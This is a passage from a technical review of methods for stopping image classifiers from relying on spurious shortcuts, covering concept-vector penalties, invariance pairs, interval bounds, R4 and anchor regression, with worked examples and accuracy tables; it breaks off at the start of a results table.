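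Dreyer and colleagues tested the vectors with artefacts they could insert themselves: the brightness change, the hidden message and a timestamp on ImageNet photographs. They passed each image through the network with and without the artefact to measure the true movement, then compared the average movement with each CAV. In VGG-16, the correlation-based vectors had a cosine of over 0.9 with the average movement, while the regression-based ones (support vector machines and ridge, lasso and logistic regression) were below 0.6. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 gave similar results. The vectors aligned less closely with the movement of single images, partly because some images barely change, such as a dark photograph given a black timestamp.

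Heatmaps would not have revealed the difference in alignment, because every type of vector, including the badly aligned ones, highlighted the right parts of the image for all three inserted artefacts. A badly aligned direction can therefore still produce a usable mask.

*Navigating Neural Space* repeated the comparison in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on three datasets, including one of synthetic birds whose class depends on a single body part. The pattern vectors were better aligned with the true direction in every layer, while the filters separated the clusters better, as expected from the patch example. Rescaling the coordinates beforehand brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the pattern vectors were still better aligned.

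These tests require inserting the artefact, and anyone who can do that can use the average shift in activations as the shortcut direction, without a concept activation vector (CAV). CAVs are useful when people can recognise a shortcut but can't insert it, and in those cases nobody can measure how well the CAV aligns with the shortcut direction.

The difference of means also fails when the shortcut is correlated with the core feature. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images over water show waterbirds (1,057 of 1,241), compared with 1.6% of the images over land (56 of 3,554). If bird and background contribute separately to the representation, the difference between the average water image and the average land image contains the background change plus about 84% of the difference between the two kinds of bird. Comparing images within one class avoids this, but the training set has only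 56 images of waterbirds over land.

### What a tilted direction costs

The linear example can turn these cosines into accuracies. Add a third feature $x_3$ that is pure noise with variance 1 and has no relation to the label. Suppose that the estimated direction $h$ lies between the axes of $x_2$ and $x_3$, with cosine $c$ to the true shortcut axis, and let $r=\sqrt{1-c^2}$. A very heavy penalty forces the sensitivity along $h$ to zero:

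$$c\,w_2+r\,w_3=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_3=-\frac{c}{r}\,w_2 .$$

The classifier can therefore keep using the shortcut if it puts an opposing weight on the irrelevant feature. The price is extra noise. The shortcut now enters the score as $x_2-(c/r)\,x_3$, and its noise variance rises from 0.25 to $n=0.25+c^2/r^2$. The best weights are again inversely proportional to the noise variances, so $w_2/w_1=1/n$ and

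$$\text{Acc}_{\text{reversed}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-1/n}{\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right).$$

| Cosine with the true direction | Angle | Shortcut weight when core weight is 1 | Accuracy, shortcut agrees | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.11 | 85.3% | 80.3% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.22 | 86.5% | 75.9% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.49 | 88.9% | 66.1% |
| 0.6 | 53° | 1.23 | 93.2% | 43.9% |
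| 0 | 90° | 4 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

With a vector as good as the correlation-based ones, accuracy on the reversed group is about 8 points lower. At a cosine of 0.6, which the regression-based vectors didn't reach, accuracy is below chance. These figures are for an unlimited penalty weight, so a heavier penalty can't improve them.

Accuracy on the reversed group depends heavily on how much the irrelevant feature varies. If its standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, a cosine of 0.9 between the penalised direction and the shortcut direction gives an accuracy of only 57%. If the feature doesn't vary at all, the classifier can use its weight to cancel the penalty without adding noise to its predictions, and accuracy stays at 9%. A representation with hundreds of coordinates probably has many directions along which the data hardly vary. An ordinary penalty on large weights gives some protection, because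 the irrelevant feature's weight must be about twice as large as the shortcut weight to cancel the penalty at a cosine of 0.9, and about seven times as large at 0.99.

The failure is also easy to miss because a common check measures the trained model's sensitivity along the CAV, and that sensitivity is exactly zero in every row of the table.

### Pairs that differ only in the shortcut

An edited copy of an image shows how that particular image changes with the shortcut, so there is no need to choose a single direction for every image. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) trains on such pairs: the same digit in red and green, the same bird over land and water, and the same face as a man and as a woman.

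For each image they compute a table $R$ of how much every feature in the last layer contributes to every class score. They then penalise the distance between the tables of the two images in a pair, $\|R-R'\|$, averaged over pairs. If the distance is zero, both images get the same scores. This penalty handles a large change of background directly, whereas a gradient penalty controls only the immediate neighbourhood of a training point. A network could also make the distance zero by giving every image the same table, so a second term keeps the tables of images from different classes at least a set distance apart.

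Training with pairs still requires weighting the penalty properly. Surner and colleagues count how often the two images of a pair get different predictions. If that happens too often, they shrink the ordinary training gradient to a fixed fraction of the corrective one. When they applied the classification and distance losses together without this scaling, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 10.2% on ColorMNIST, and worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 33.1% on a version of Waterbirds without minority groups.

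Few pairs are needed if they are good. The bird result used 124 pairs (2.6% of the training set), and 40 pairs gave 83.9%. On ColorMNIST, 40 pairs gave 67.6% and 1,208 gave the full 72.8%. The edited half of each bird pair is an image from one of the missing groups, so Surner and colleagues are a little generous in describing the bird result as extrapolation to unseen groups.

Poorly matched pairs reduce accuracy more. On ColorMNIST, Surner and colleagues replaced the recoloured copies with two different images of the same digit, so the handwriting changed as well as the colour. Random pairs gave 62.6% accuracy. Pairing the most similar images raised this to 67.2%, but they measured similarity with a model trained on greyscale images, so the measure already did not depend on colour.

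Pairs are harder to make for portraits, because recolouring an image cannot change a person's gender. Surner and colleagues drew 1,300 CelebA images from each group, including nearly all the blond men, and used an image-editing model to change the gender but keep the hair colour. They discarded edits that also changed the hair colour, skin tone or head pose. The remaining pairs still have a systematic flaw, because one image in each is real and the other is generated, so they also teach the classifier to ignore that difference. Worst-group accuracy reached 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points over ten runs, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training. Better pairs might raise it further, but gender and hairstyle are so closely linked in photographs that an edit which changes only one of them may not look like a real person.

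### Estimated causal effects

A gull in front of a forest is still a waterbird, so the background has no causal effect on the label. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) estimates each attribute's causal effect on the label and uses the estimate to decide how far the classifier may rely on that attribute. The method requires a list of candidate attributes, but users don't have to specify in advance which ones are spurious.

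It is hard to estimate a feature's effect on the label from observational data. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with only 1.6% of those with land backgrounds. This gap of about 84 points is pure correlation. Comparing images of the same species on different backgrounds removes it, but this requires a good measurement of the core feature and enough images of each species on both backgrounds, which is impossible if the data lack the minority groups (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water).

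If the core feature is measured with noise, part of its effect is attributed to the shortcut. In the linear example, with $x_1$ held fixed, the best prediction of the label rises by 2/3 for each unit of the shortcut, even though the shortcut has no effect on the label.

The comparison fails on ColorMNIST even when shape is measured perfectly, because colour depends on the noisy label and so carries information about the label that shape lacks. Among the digits 5–9, three quarters have label 1. If colour matches the label 90% of the time, 96% of these digits in the colour that goes with label 1 have that label, compared with 25% of those in the other colour. Comparing digits of the same shape would therefore give colour an estimated effect of 71 percentage points, although recolouring a digit does not change its label.

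### Directions from the model's own mistakes

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses a trained model's errors to find shortcuts without shortcut labels. If a model classifies a landbird over a lake as a waterbird, it is probably relying on some feature that the image shares with images of real waterbirds. The method collects confident predictions on held-out images and groups the images by predicted class, whether or not the prediction is correct. It then searches for a small set of directions in the representation such that the part of each image's representation along them is enough to produce the same prediction. The resulting subspace has several dimensions, so it suits a complicated shortcut better than a single vector does.

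The method needs held-out images on which the shortcut misleads the model. It also assumes that the shortcut explains the shared mistakes. But a model can mistake a landbird for a waterbird because the two look alike, and when labels are noisy, a correct prediction can count as a mistake. If a model classified ColorMNIST by shape alone, the images counted as errors would be those with flipped labels, and they would share their shape with the other images in the predicted class. The search would then identify shape, the core feature, as a shortcut.

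Zheng and colleagues retrain the last layer to classify whole images correctly while making its loss on the shortcut part as large as possible. This is different from flattening the boundary along the directions they find. A flat classifier's output would not depend on the shortcut part, whereas this objective rewards predicting the wrong class from it.

### Correlation with the label

SITAR penalises the coordinates most correlated with the label, so it needs only the class labels. This choice relies on Pal and colleagues' stated assumption that, in a representation that gives separate features separate coordinates, simple shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than complex core features do.

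Pal and colleagues tested it on ColorMNIST, which is built so that colour correlates more strongly with the label than shape does. With two equally common classes, a feature that disagrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of cases has a correlation of $1-2p$ with it. Shape disagrees in 25% of cases because of label noise, and colour in 10%, so shape can reach at most 0.5, while colour has 0.8. They trained an autoencoder without labels and found one coordinate with a correlation of about 0.72. Moving along it changed the colour and largely kept the shape, while some coordinates with low correlations changed the shape and not the colour. This is good evidence that the autoencoder encoded colour in a separate coordinate, but it doesn't test whether shortcuts in general correlate more strongly with labels than the intended features do. Without the label noise, shape would have the higher correlation,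 at 1 compared with 0.8 for colour.

In their CelebA experiment, Pal and colleagues removed the minority groups, so gender and hair colour both matched the label perfectly in training. Any gap in the scores must then come from how the autoencoder represents the two features. Varying the highest-scoring coordinate changed apparent gender and left hair colour almost fixed, which supports the assumption for this dataset.

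The linear example shows what happens if the core feature also sits on one highly predictive axis. Rescale both features to a standard deviation of 1, as the autoencoder's loss encourages. The core feature then has a score of 0.71 and the shortcut 0.89, so the shortcut correlates more strongly with the label, as the assumption requires. SITAR's penalty multiplies each squared weight by the squared score. In terms of the original weights, the scores and the rescaling cancel exactly, and the penalty becomes $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. The solution is

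$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=\frac{1+\lambda}{0.25+\lambda},$$

which falls from 4 towards 1 but never below it. Accuracy on reversed examples climbs from 9% towards 50% and never gets past chance. If the core feature is the more reliable one, the penalty does harm. Swapping the two noise levels gives 91% on reversed examples without any penalty, and a heavy penalty drags this down towards 50%.

Pal and colleagues reply that correlations spread evenly over many coordinates bring only a mild penalty, and the example supports this. Suppose four noisier coordinates replace $x_1$, each with a correlation of 0.45, and their average is as informative as $x_1$. Under a heavy penalty, the shortcut's weight relative to the core feature falls to 1/4 instead of 1, and accuracy on reversed examples approaches 77%. With more coordinates, accuracy approaches 84%, the best possible.

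By the same arithmetic, a shortcut survives the penalty if it is spread over several coordinates, as a lake background made of colour, texture and shoreline might be. If the shortcut occupies four coordinates and the core feature one, the ratio stays at 4 however heavy the penalty is. A heavy penalty of this kind therefore favours whichever feature occupies more coordinates, at least in a linear classifier. This fits Pal and colleagues' finding that SITAR's accuracy on ColorMNIST falls back to about 10% when the autoencoder leaves colour spread over many coordinates.

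## What the penalty guarantees when the data shift

Even if the shortcut direction $u$ is correct, guaranteeing accuracy on shifted data requires two more conditions. First, the model's sensitivity along $u$ must be low everywhere an example might move, not just at the training examples. This requires a smooth model or training that covers the space in between. Second, the test data must differ from the training data only by movements along $u$, because otherwise low sensitivity along $u$ does not guarantee accuracy.

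### Zero gradient at every training point

A gradient penalty can be exactly zero while the classifier relies entirely on the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut $x_2$ takes only the values $-1$ and $+1$ in training, like the two colours in ColorMNIST, and the network has learned the score

$$s(x_2)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } x_2\le -0.5\\ 2x_2 & \text{if } -0.5<x_2<0.5\\ 1 & \text{if } x_2\ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

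At every training example, the score equals the shortcut and the slope is zero. The score changes only between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, where there are no training data. Two ReLU units are enough to represent this function.

Smoothing the whole model can rule out a function that rises from $-1$ to 1 over a distance of 2, because such a function has a slope of at least 1 somewhere and smoothing can keep every slope below 1. However, the same limit applies along the core feature, where the model may need a steep slope if the two classes lie close together.

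The toy network of Heo and colleagues, with its curved boundary, is a milder case of the same failure. The smoothing that straightened the boundary was weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Their Theorem 1 is meant to show that this is a general problem. It concerns Gaussian-process regression, which predicts the output at a new point from its similarity to the training points. A length scale for each feature sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs become unrelated. Write $\kappa$ for the average of one over the squared length scale, so that a small $\kappa$ means a smooth function. If the slope along the shortcut is zero at every training point, the theorem states that

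$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;2\delta\kappa\;\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The only way to make the right-hand side small for all inputs is to make $\kappa$ small. One could in principle smooth the shortcut feature alone, but Heo and colleagues point out that a deep network has no separate length scale for each feature. Weight decay smooths everything.

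The proof is closer to a heuristic argument. It averages over the length scales while holding fixed coefficients that depend on them, and it multiplies inequalities by coefficients that may be negative, which would reverse the inequalities. The ramp above shows that zero gradients at the training points do not guarantee anything by themselves.

For a two-layer ReLU network, Heo and colleagues limit the change in output to a multiple of

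$$\big(\|\beta\|^2+\|w\|^2\big)\,\|\Delta x\|,$$

where $w$ and $\beta$ are the weights of the two layers and $\Delta x$ is the change in the shortcut features. Their derivation uses the zero gradients, but the same limit holds for any such network without them. A ReLU unit never changes by more than its input does, so unit $j$ contributes at most $|\beta_j|\,\|w_j\|\,\|\Delta x\|$, and adding up the units gives the result. The whole guarantee therefore comes from the size of the weights, and the gradient penalty adds nothing to it.

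### Training on changed shortcuts

The alternative is to put training examples into the gap. Heo and colleagues add a second loss on copies of each image with the marked features changed. With $m$ for the mask (1 on irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere) and $\odot$ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the objective is

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\max_{|\xi_i|\le r}\;\ell\big(f(x+m\odot\xi),\,y\big).$$

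The label stays the same when the shortcut changes. This rules out the ramp if $r$ is large enough, because a training image with $x_2=1$ now has copies at $x_2=-1$, which the ramp misclassifies.

Theorem 2 of Heo and colleagues bounds the change in output after such training by $2C\kappa\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the shortcut axis from any input to a training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. The coverage term $C$ is the largest distance along that axis from any input to one on which the model has a low loss. Good coverage makes $C$ small, so the bound can be small even when $\kappa$ is not.

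The bound omits a term for the variation in output that a low loss still allows. To correct it, suppose that the slope along the shortcut is at most $L$, and that changing only the shortcut, by at most $C$, can turn any input into one whose output is within $\eta$ of the correct value. Every output is then within $LC+\eta$ of the correct value. Two inputs that differ only in the shortcut have the same correct value, so their outputs differ by at most $2(LC+\eta)$.

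The worst change is hard to find, and the easiest approximation is to average over random changes. Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues shows how this fails when there are many shortcut features. Suppose $D$ shortcut features all equal the label $y$ exactly, and one core feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each shortcut feature. A linear model then gives each shortcut feature the weight $1/(D+K)$ and the core feature the weight $K/(D+K)$. With $K=10$, one shortcut feature gets 9% of the total weight, ten together get 50%, and a hundred together get 91%. Their share grows because the model can average the shortcut features, which cancels the independent noise.

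Heo and colleagues present this as a weakness of perturbation training and recommend adding a gradient penalty to compensate. But in a linear model with squared error, noise with variance 1 is equivalent to a gradient penalty with weight 1, so a gradient penalty of fixed weight fails in the same way. If a total weight $W$ is spread evenly over $D$ features, the penalty $\sum_d w_d^2$ equals $W^2/D$, which shrinks as $D$ grows.

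A true worst-case search avoids the problem, because changing every feature by $r$ in the harmful direction moves the output by $rW$, whatever $D$ is. Independent noise with standard deviation $r$ typically moves it by only $rW/\sqrt D$, which is a twentieth as much for 400 features. Adding the same random amount to all $D$ features would also work, because the noise would no longer cancel. Such shared noise is closer to how a real shortcut behaves, since changing a colour patch changes all its pixels together.

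### Bounds that cover a whole region

A search by gradient steps finds stronger perturbations than random sampling does, but it can miss the worst one. Interval bound propagation gives up on finding the worst perturbation and calculates a limit on its effect. Each marked pixel gets an interval of allowed values, and each layer turns the intervals it receives into intervals for its outputs. If the inputs to a linear layer lie between $l$ and $h$, its outputs lie between

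$$W^+l+W^-h+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad W^+h+W^-l+b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. A ReLU unit applies to both ends of its interval, since it never decreases.

The ramp shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. As a network, it is

$$s=2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2+0.5)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)-1 .$$

For $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1, the first unit lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. The calculated interval for the score is $[-2,2]$, which correctly allows for a change of sign but is wider than the true range of $[-1,1]$. It is too wide because the calculation treats the two units as if they could vary separately, although both depend on $x_2$.

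Heo and colleagues train on the worst case these intervals allow, with the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for every other class. If the correct class still scores highest, this proves that no change to the marked pixels within the interval can alter the prediction for that image, which a search cannot prove. The intervals get looser with every layer, so they recommend the method only for small networks, with fewer than four layers.

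Heo and colleagues measured how much the trained networks used the colour block on their version of Decoy-MNIST. The gradient with respect to the block had a median length of 0.0023 after training with a gradient penalty and 6.7 after training with interval bounds. But relative to the gradient with respect to the digit, the block gradient was 26% with the gradient penalty and only 5% with interval bounds. The gradient penalty had flattened the whole function, including its response to the digit.

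Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combine the two ideas in a method called R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"). It penalises the largest gradient anywhere in a region around the training image:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le r}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\| .$$

On the ramp, the ordinary gradient penalty at $x_2=1$ is zero, but this one is 2 once $r$ exceeds 0.5. Three methods approximate the maximum. Rand-R4 samples random perturbations and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches by gradient steps. Cert-R4 extends interval bounds to the backward pass, which also consists of multiplications and additions, to get an interval containing every possible gradient. This takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. Only Cert-R4 gives an upper bound on the maximum, because the other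 two can miss it.

If the gradient on the marked features never exceeds $\delta$ in the region, moving a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $\delta r$, because the change is the integral of the slope. Ghitu and colleagues derive the looser bound $\delta r(1+r/2)$, but their proof wrongly assumes that a bounded gradient implies equally bounded second derivatives. For example, $\sin(100x)/100$ has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of up to 100. The interval method of Heo and colleagues bounds the output itself over the whole interval, so it already accounts for higher-order effects, contrary to what Ghitu and colleagues argue from the extra term in their bound.

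A second theoretical comparison has a similar problem. For a linear model with $k$ irrelevant features, Ghitu and colleagues derive a bound on the irrelevant weights that grows with $\sqrt k$ under interval training but not under R4. The $\sqrt k$ appears because they bound each weight separately. If the output changes by at most $\tau$ over a ball of radius $r$, the vector of irrelevant weights has length at most $\tau/r$ for any $k$.

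R4 may still have an advantage. The interval training loss is already fairly low once the correct class has the highest score in the worst case, even if the scores vary a lot, whereas R4 penalises the variation itself. Ghitu and colleagues report higher accuracy with R4 than with earlier methods in most of their comparisons.

The printed formulas for the three approximations need a correction because they penalise the difference between the gradient at a perturbed image and the gradient at the original. The linear score $s=x_2$ has the same gradient everywhere, so its printed penalty is zero even though the classifier uses only the shortcut. This may be a notation error, since the main objective and the appendix's version for text both penalise the gradient itself.

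One of their experiments supports the claim that gradient penalties depend on smoothing. On Decoy-MNIST, the worst-group accuracy of the earlier methods depended strongly on the amount of weight decay but hardly at all on how many training images had masks. Cert-R4 needed no weight decay and failed only when there were no masks.

### From low sensitivity to accuracy

Now suppose the first step has succeeded. The score difference $s$ between two classes has a sensitivity of at most $L$ along $u$, at every point an example might pass through. Suppose the shift moves each example along $u$ by some amount $a$, with $|a|\le t$. Then

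$$|s(z+au)-s(z)|=\left|\int_0^a D_us(z+bu)\,db\right|\le L|a|\le Lt .$$

If the margin $|s(z)|$ is greater than $Lt$, the score can't change sign, so the prediction can't flip. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the winning score and each of the others. With labels $y=\pm1$, accuracy on the shifted data is therefore at least the share of original examples that the classifier gets right with a margin above $Lt$:

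$$\text{Acc}_{\text{shifted}}\;\ge\;P\big(y\,s(z)>Lt\big).$$

The bound holds within each group as well as on average.

We can check it on the linear example from earlier, where reversing the shortcut moves $x_2$ by 2. At $\lambda=3.75$, the shortcut weight is 0.25 when the core weight is 1, so $Lt=0.5$. The guaranteed accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.25-0.5}{\sqrt{1+0.25^2/4}}\right)=77.2\%,$$

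exactly the accuracy on reversed examples in the earlier table. The bound is exact here because the sensitivity is the same everywhere and every reversal moves the score in the harmful direction by the full $Lt$. In a curved network, the largest slope may occur at only a few points, and then the true accuracy can be much higher than the bound.

Halving every score halves both the margins and $L$, so the guarantee doesn't change. A small gradient is good evidence only if the margins are large relative to it.

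### Stretching the representation

When the penalty applies to a representation inside the network, training can lower the penalty without making the classifier less dependent on the shortcut. Suppose the encoder multiplies the shortcut coordinate by 10 and the classifier divides the corresponding weight by 10. Every prediction stays the same. The sensitivity $L$ falls to a tenth of its previous value and the squared penalty to a hundredth, but the distance $t$ that an example moves when the shortcut changes grows tenfold, so the product $Lt$ stays the same.

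In the linear example, this would reduce the effective penalty weight from 3.75 to 0.0375, and accuracy on reversed examples would be about 11% instead of 77%. Dividing the penalty by the length of the whole gradient, as Pahde and colleagues did with their pixel masks, doesn't prevent this, because stretching one coordinate also lowers its share of the gradient.

Freezing the encoder prevents this rescaling, which is another benefit of the frozen layers in Dreyer and colleagues' method. A penalty on the input pixels is also safe because the network can't change the scale of its input. If the encoder has to keep learning, the penalty can multiply each squared slope by the variance of its coordinate. Stretching a coordinate by $k$ multiplies its variance by $k^2$ and divides the squared slope by $k^2$, so their product stays the same. Comparing the outputs for two real images that differ only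 in the shortcut also avoids the problem, because that comparison doesn't depend on the units of the representation.

In SITAR, only the autoencoder's pull towards a standard spread limits the stretching, and a rough calculation suggests this protection is partial. If the autoencoder's loss has full weight, its reconstruction part is ignored, and the shortcut coordinate has a mean square of 1 before stretching, then stretching by $k$ makes the coordinate's contribution to that loss $k^2/2$ and reduces a sensitivity penalty of $P$ to $P/k^2$. For $P$ above $1/2$, the stretch that minimises the sum of these two terms is $k^2=\sqrt{2P}$, and the sum is then $\sqrt{2P}$. Making the penalty 100 times heavier therefore makes the combined loss from relying on the shortcut only 10 times as large.

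Pal and colleagues do guard against a related problem, in which training disguises the shortcut by lowering its correlation with the label. They compute the shortcut scores from detached latent means, so no gradient flows back through the scores to the encoder to encourage this directly.

### What an exactly flat boundary preserves

If the boundary is exactly flat along $u$, the size of the margin and the length of the move no longer matter. Let $c(z)$ be the predicted class, with $c(z+au)=c(z)$ for every move that can occur. Suppose the shift moves each example by its own amount $a$ and leaves its label unchanged. An example that the classifier got right before the shift is still right afterwards, and one that it got wrong is still wrong. Averaging over the data gives

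$$P\big(c(z+au)=y\big)=P\big(c(z)=y\big).$$

The amount $a$ may be random and may depend on the label, so the result covers a shortcut whose relationship with the label reverses, a case where an ordinary classifier fails badly. The result also explains the last row of the linear table, where accuracy is 84.1% whether or not the shortcut agrees with the label.

A flat classifier can still be more accurate in some groups than in others. The result applies to the same birds before and after a change of background, but the waterbirds photographed over land may be different birds from those photographed over water. A flat classifier can only use the core features, so its accuracy in each group depends on how clear those features are in that group. If the average core signal in one group of the linear example were 0.5 instead of 1, the flat classifier would be 69.1% accurate in that group and 84.1%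 accurate in the others.

The flat classifier's accuracy can differ between groups with different labels even when the core signal is equally strong in both. Moving its threshold from 0 to 0.5 gives 69.1% accuracy on the positive class and 93.3% on the negative class, while the boundary stays parallel to the shortcut axis.

The skin-lesion data may contain a real case. Heo and colleagues suggest that harmless lesions with a coloured patch are easier to classify, even for a model that ignores the patch, because these images are consistently at a smaller scale. If so, higher accuracy in that group would not prove that a model uses the patch.

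The result also does not cover shifts in other directions, and flattening can make those more damaging. If the shift in the linear example instead moves the core feature by 2 towards the wrong class and leaves the shortcut alone, the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls only from 98.7% to 91.0%, because it puts most of its weight on the shortcut. The flat classifier's accuracy falls from 84.1% to 15.9%. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk when a dataset contains several shortcuts, since a model that stops using one may rely more on another.

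### An exact theorem for a finite penalty

Exact flatness protects against shifts of any size, but it loses whatever the shortcut still contributes when the shift is small. A finite penalty stops short of exact flatness. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) prove that, for linear models that predict a number, each finite penalty weight is the best choice for a particular set of shifts.

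Their method uses an anchor $A$, a variable that affects the data without being affected by them, such as the experimental batch or the place where someone collected the sample. The aim is to predict $Y$ from $X$ with $bX$, and there may be hidden variables that influence both. All relationships are linear and all averages are zero. The prediction error then splits into a part that varies with the anchor and a remainder $e$ that is independent of it:

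$$Y-bX=kA+e .$$

The number $k$, which depends on $b$, measures how sensitive the error is to the anchor. Ordinary least squares minimises $k^2\,\mathbb E[A^2]+\mathbb E[e^2]$. Anchor regression multiplies the first term by a weight $\gamma$.

With a single anchor, the proof takes one line. Suppose that in the test data the anchor takes a new value $t$. The average squared error is then $k^2t^2+\mathbb E[e^2]$. Its largest value over all shifts with $t^2\le\gamma\,\mathbb E[A^2]$ is

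$$\max_t\big(k^2t^2+\mathbb E[e^2]\big)=\gamma\,k^2\,\mathbb E[A^2]+\mathbb E[e^2],$$

which is the training objective of anchor regression. Minimising that objective therefore minimises the worst squared error over these shifts. A weight of $\gamma=5$ protects against shifts of up to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ times the typical size of the anchor in training.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which $A$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$. The hidden variable $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. Anchor regression with penalty weight $\gamma$ then gives $X$ the coefficient $b=(\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$. If $A$ is set to $t$ at test time, the expected squared error is $(1-b)^2(t^2+1)+(3-b)^2+1$.

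| Penalty weight $\gamma$ | Coefficient $b$ | Error at $t=0$ | Error at $t=1$ (as in training) | Error at $t=2.24$ | Error at $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| no upper limit | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The unlimited penalty recovers the true causal effect of $X$ on $Y$, which is 1, and its error is the same for every shift. But a predictor with $\gamma=5$, the classifier's counterpart here, has a smaller error up to about $t=3.5$, so the unlimited penalty is better only for larger shifts. The review *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) adds that the match between $\gamma$ and a set of shifts holds even when the data can't identify the causal effect.

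Anchor regression penalises the sensitivity of the error, whereas the methods in the earlier sections penalise the sensitivity of the output. The two penalties agree if the anchor has no effect on the target, as when a new background leaves the species unchanged. If the anchor affects the target, a good prediction should change with the anchor.

The theorem covers only the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If every hospital in the training set used the same scanner, using the hospital as an anchor does not protect against a new scanner. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also found, in a second example where the shift moves the hidden variable, that the causal coefficient predicted worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

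In the linear example, the penalty is equivalent to added noise, which gives a simpler guarantee that Rothenhäusler and colleagues take from work on measurement error. If the test data add independent noise to the shortcut, with variance up to 0.75, the solution at $\lambda=0.75$ has the lowest worst-case squared error of any linear predictor. That solution is only 50% accurate when the shortcut is reversed.

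Unlike independent noise, a reversed shortcut moves with the label, so there is no contradiction. The anchor theorem also requires shifts to be independent of the noise terms in its model, so they can't depend on the part of the label that comes from that noise. The margin bound and the exact-flatness result allow the shift to depend on the label, so they are the results that apply to a reversed shortcut.

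### Noisy proxies for the anchor

Often nobody has recorded the variable that changes between settings. In a medical dataset, it might be smoking habits or socioeconomic status, for which there are only rough indicators. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, worked out what happens to anchor regression when a noisy proxy $W=A+\text{noise}$ replaces $A$. Let $A$ have variance 1 and let $\rho$ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from $A$. The penalty uses the part of the error that $W$ can predict, whose mean square is

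$$\frac{\mathbb E[(Y-bX)W]^2}{\mathbb E[W^2]}=\rho\,k^2 .$$

The noise weakens the penalty by the factor $\rho$. A weight of $\gamma$ protects against shifts with $t^2\le\gamma$ when the penalty uses the true anchor, but only those with $t^2\le 1+\rho(\gamma-1)$ when it uses the proxy. For $\gamma=5$ and a proxy that is half noise ($\rho=1/2$), the limit on $t^2$ falls from 5 to 3, so the largest shift covered falls from 2.24 to 1.73.

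A larger $\gamma$ could make up for this if $\rho$ were known, but $\rho$ generally can't be determined from data on $X$, $Y$ and $W$. With several anchors, even knowing the noise may not be enough, because the noise can weaken protection more in some directions than in others. A $\gamma$ large enough for the noisiest direction is then too large for the rest and reduces accuracy on small shifts.

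A second proxy $Z$, with noise independent of the first, solves the problem. Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty by

$$\frac{\mathbb E[(Y-bX)W]\;\mathbb E[(Y-bX)Z]}{\mathbb E[WZ]}=k^2 .$$

The noise in $W$ is unrelated to the noise in $Z$, so neither contributes to any of the three averages, and the full guarantee holds again.

Noise in a proxy is a less serious problem than the tilted shortcut direction in the previous section. With unlimited data, the proxy's penalty is zero only if the true penalty is zero, so a heavy enough penalty still leads to the right solution. A tilted direction makes the penalty zero at the wrong solution, and no choice of penalty weight corrects this. A proxy that misses part of the anchor has the same problem. For example, if the settings differ in both staining and scanner but both proxies record only the staining, the predictor has no more protection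 against a change of scanner than least squares gives.

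## Measured effects on worst-group and out-of-distribution accuracy

In many experiments, researchers insert a shortcut into the training images, or pick a dataset with a known shortcut, and change only that shortcut at test time. These experiments test whether a penalty can turn the decision boundary when the shortcut is known in advance. There is less evidence about cases where researchers have to guess the shortcut, or about shifts that nobody designed.

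### Penalising a known direction inside the network

In 2023, Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity along a concept activation vector, on three pretrained image networks. They added each of three artificial shortcuts (brightness in hand X-rays, a hidden message in skin photographs, and a timestamp) to images of a single class. They stamped half of the tench photographs and, to make the networks rely on the timestamp, also stamped 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled them "tench". The fourth shortcut was already in the data, because CelebA portraits with a visible collar rarely show blond hair.

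They fine-tuned each network for ten passes through the data, then measured accuracy on clean images and on images that all contained the shortcut. Accuracy on the shortcut images averages over the classes, so it isn't worst-group accuracy, but like worst-group accuracy it falls when a network relies on the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the shortcut images without and with the penalty, in percent, followed by accuracy on clean images in brackets.

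| Shortcut | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
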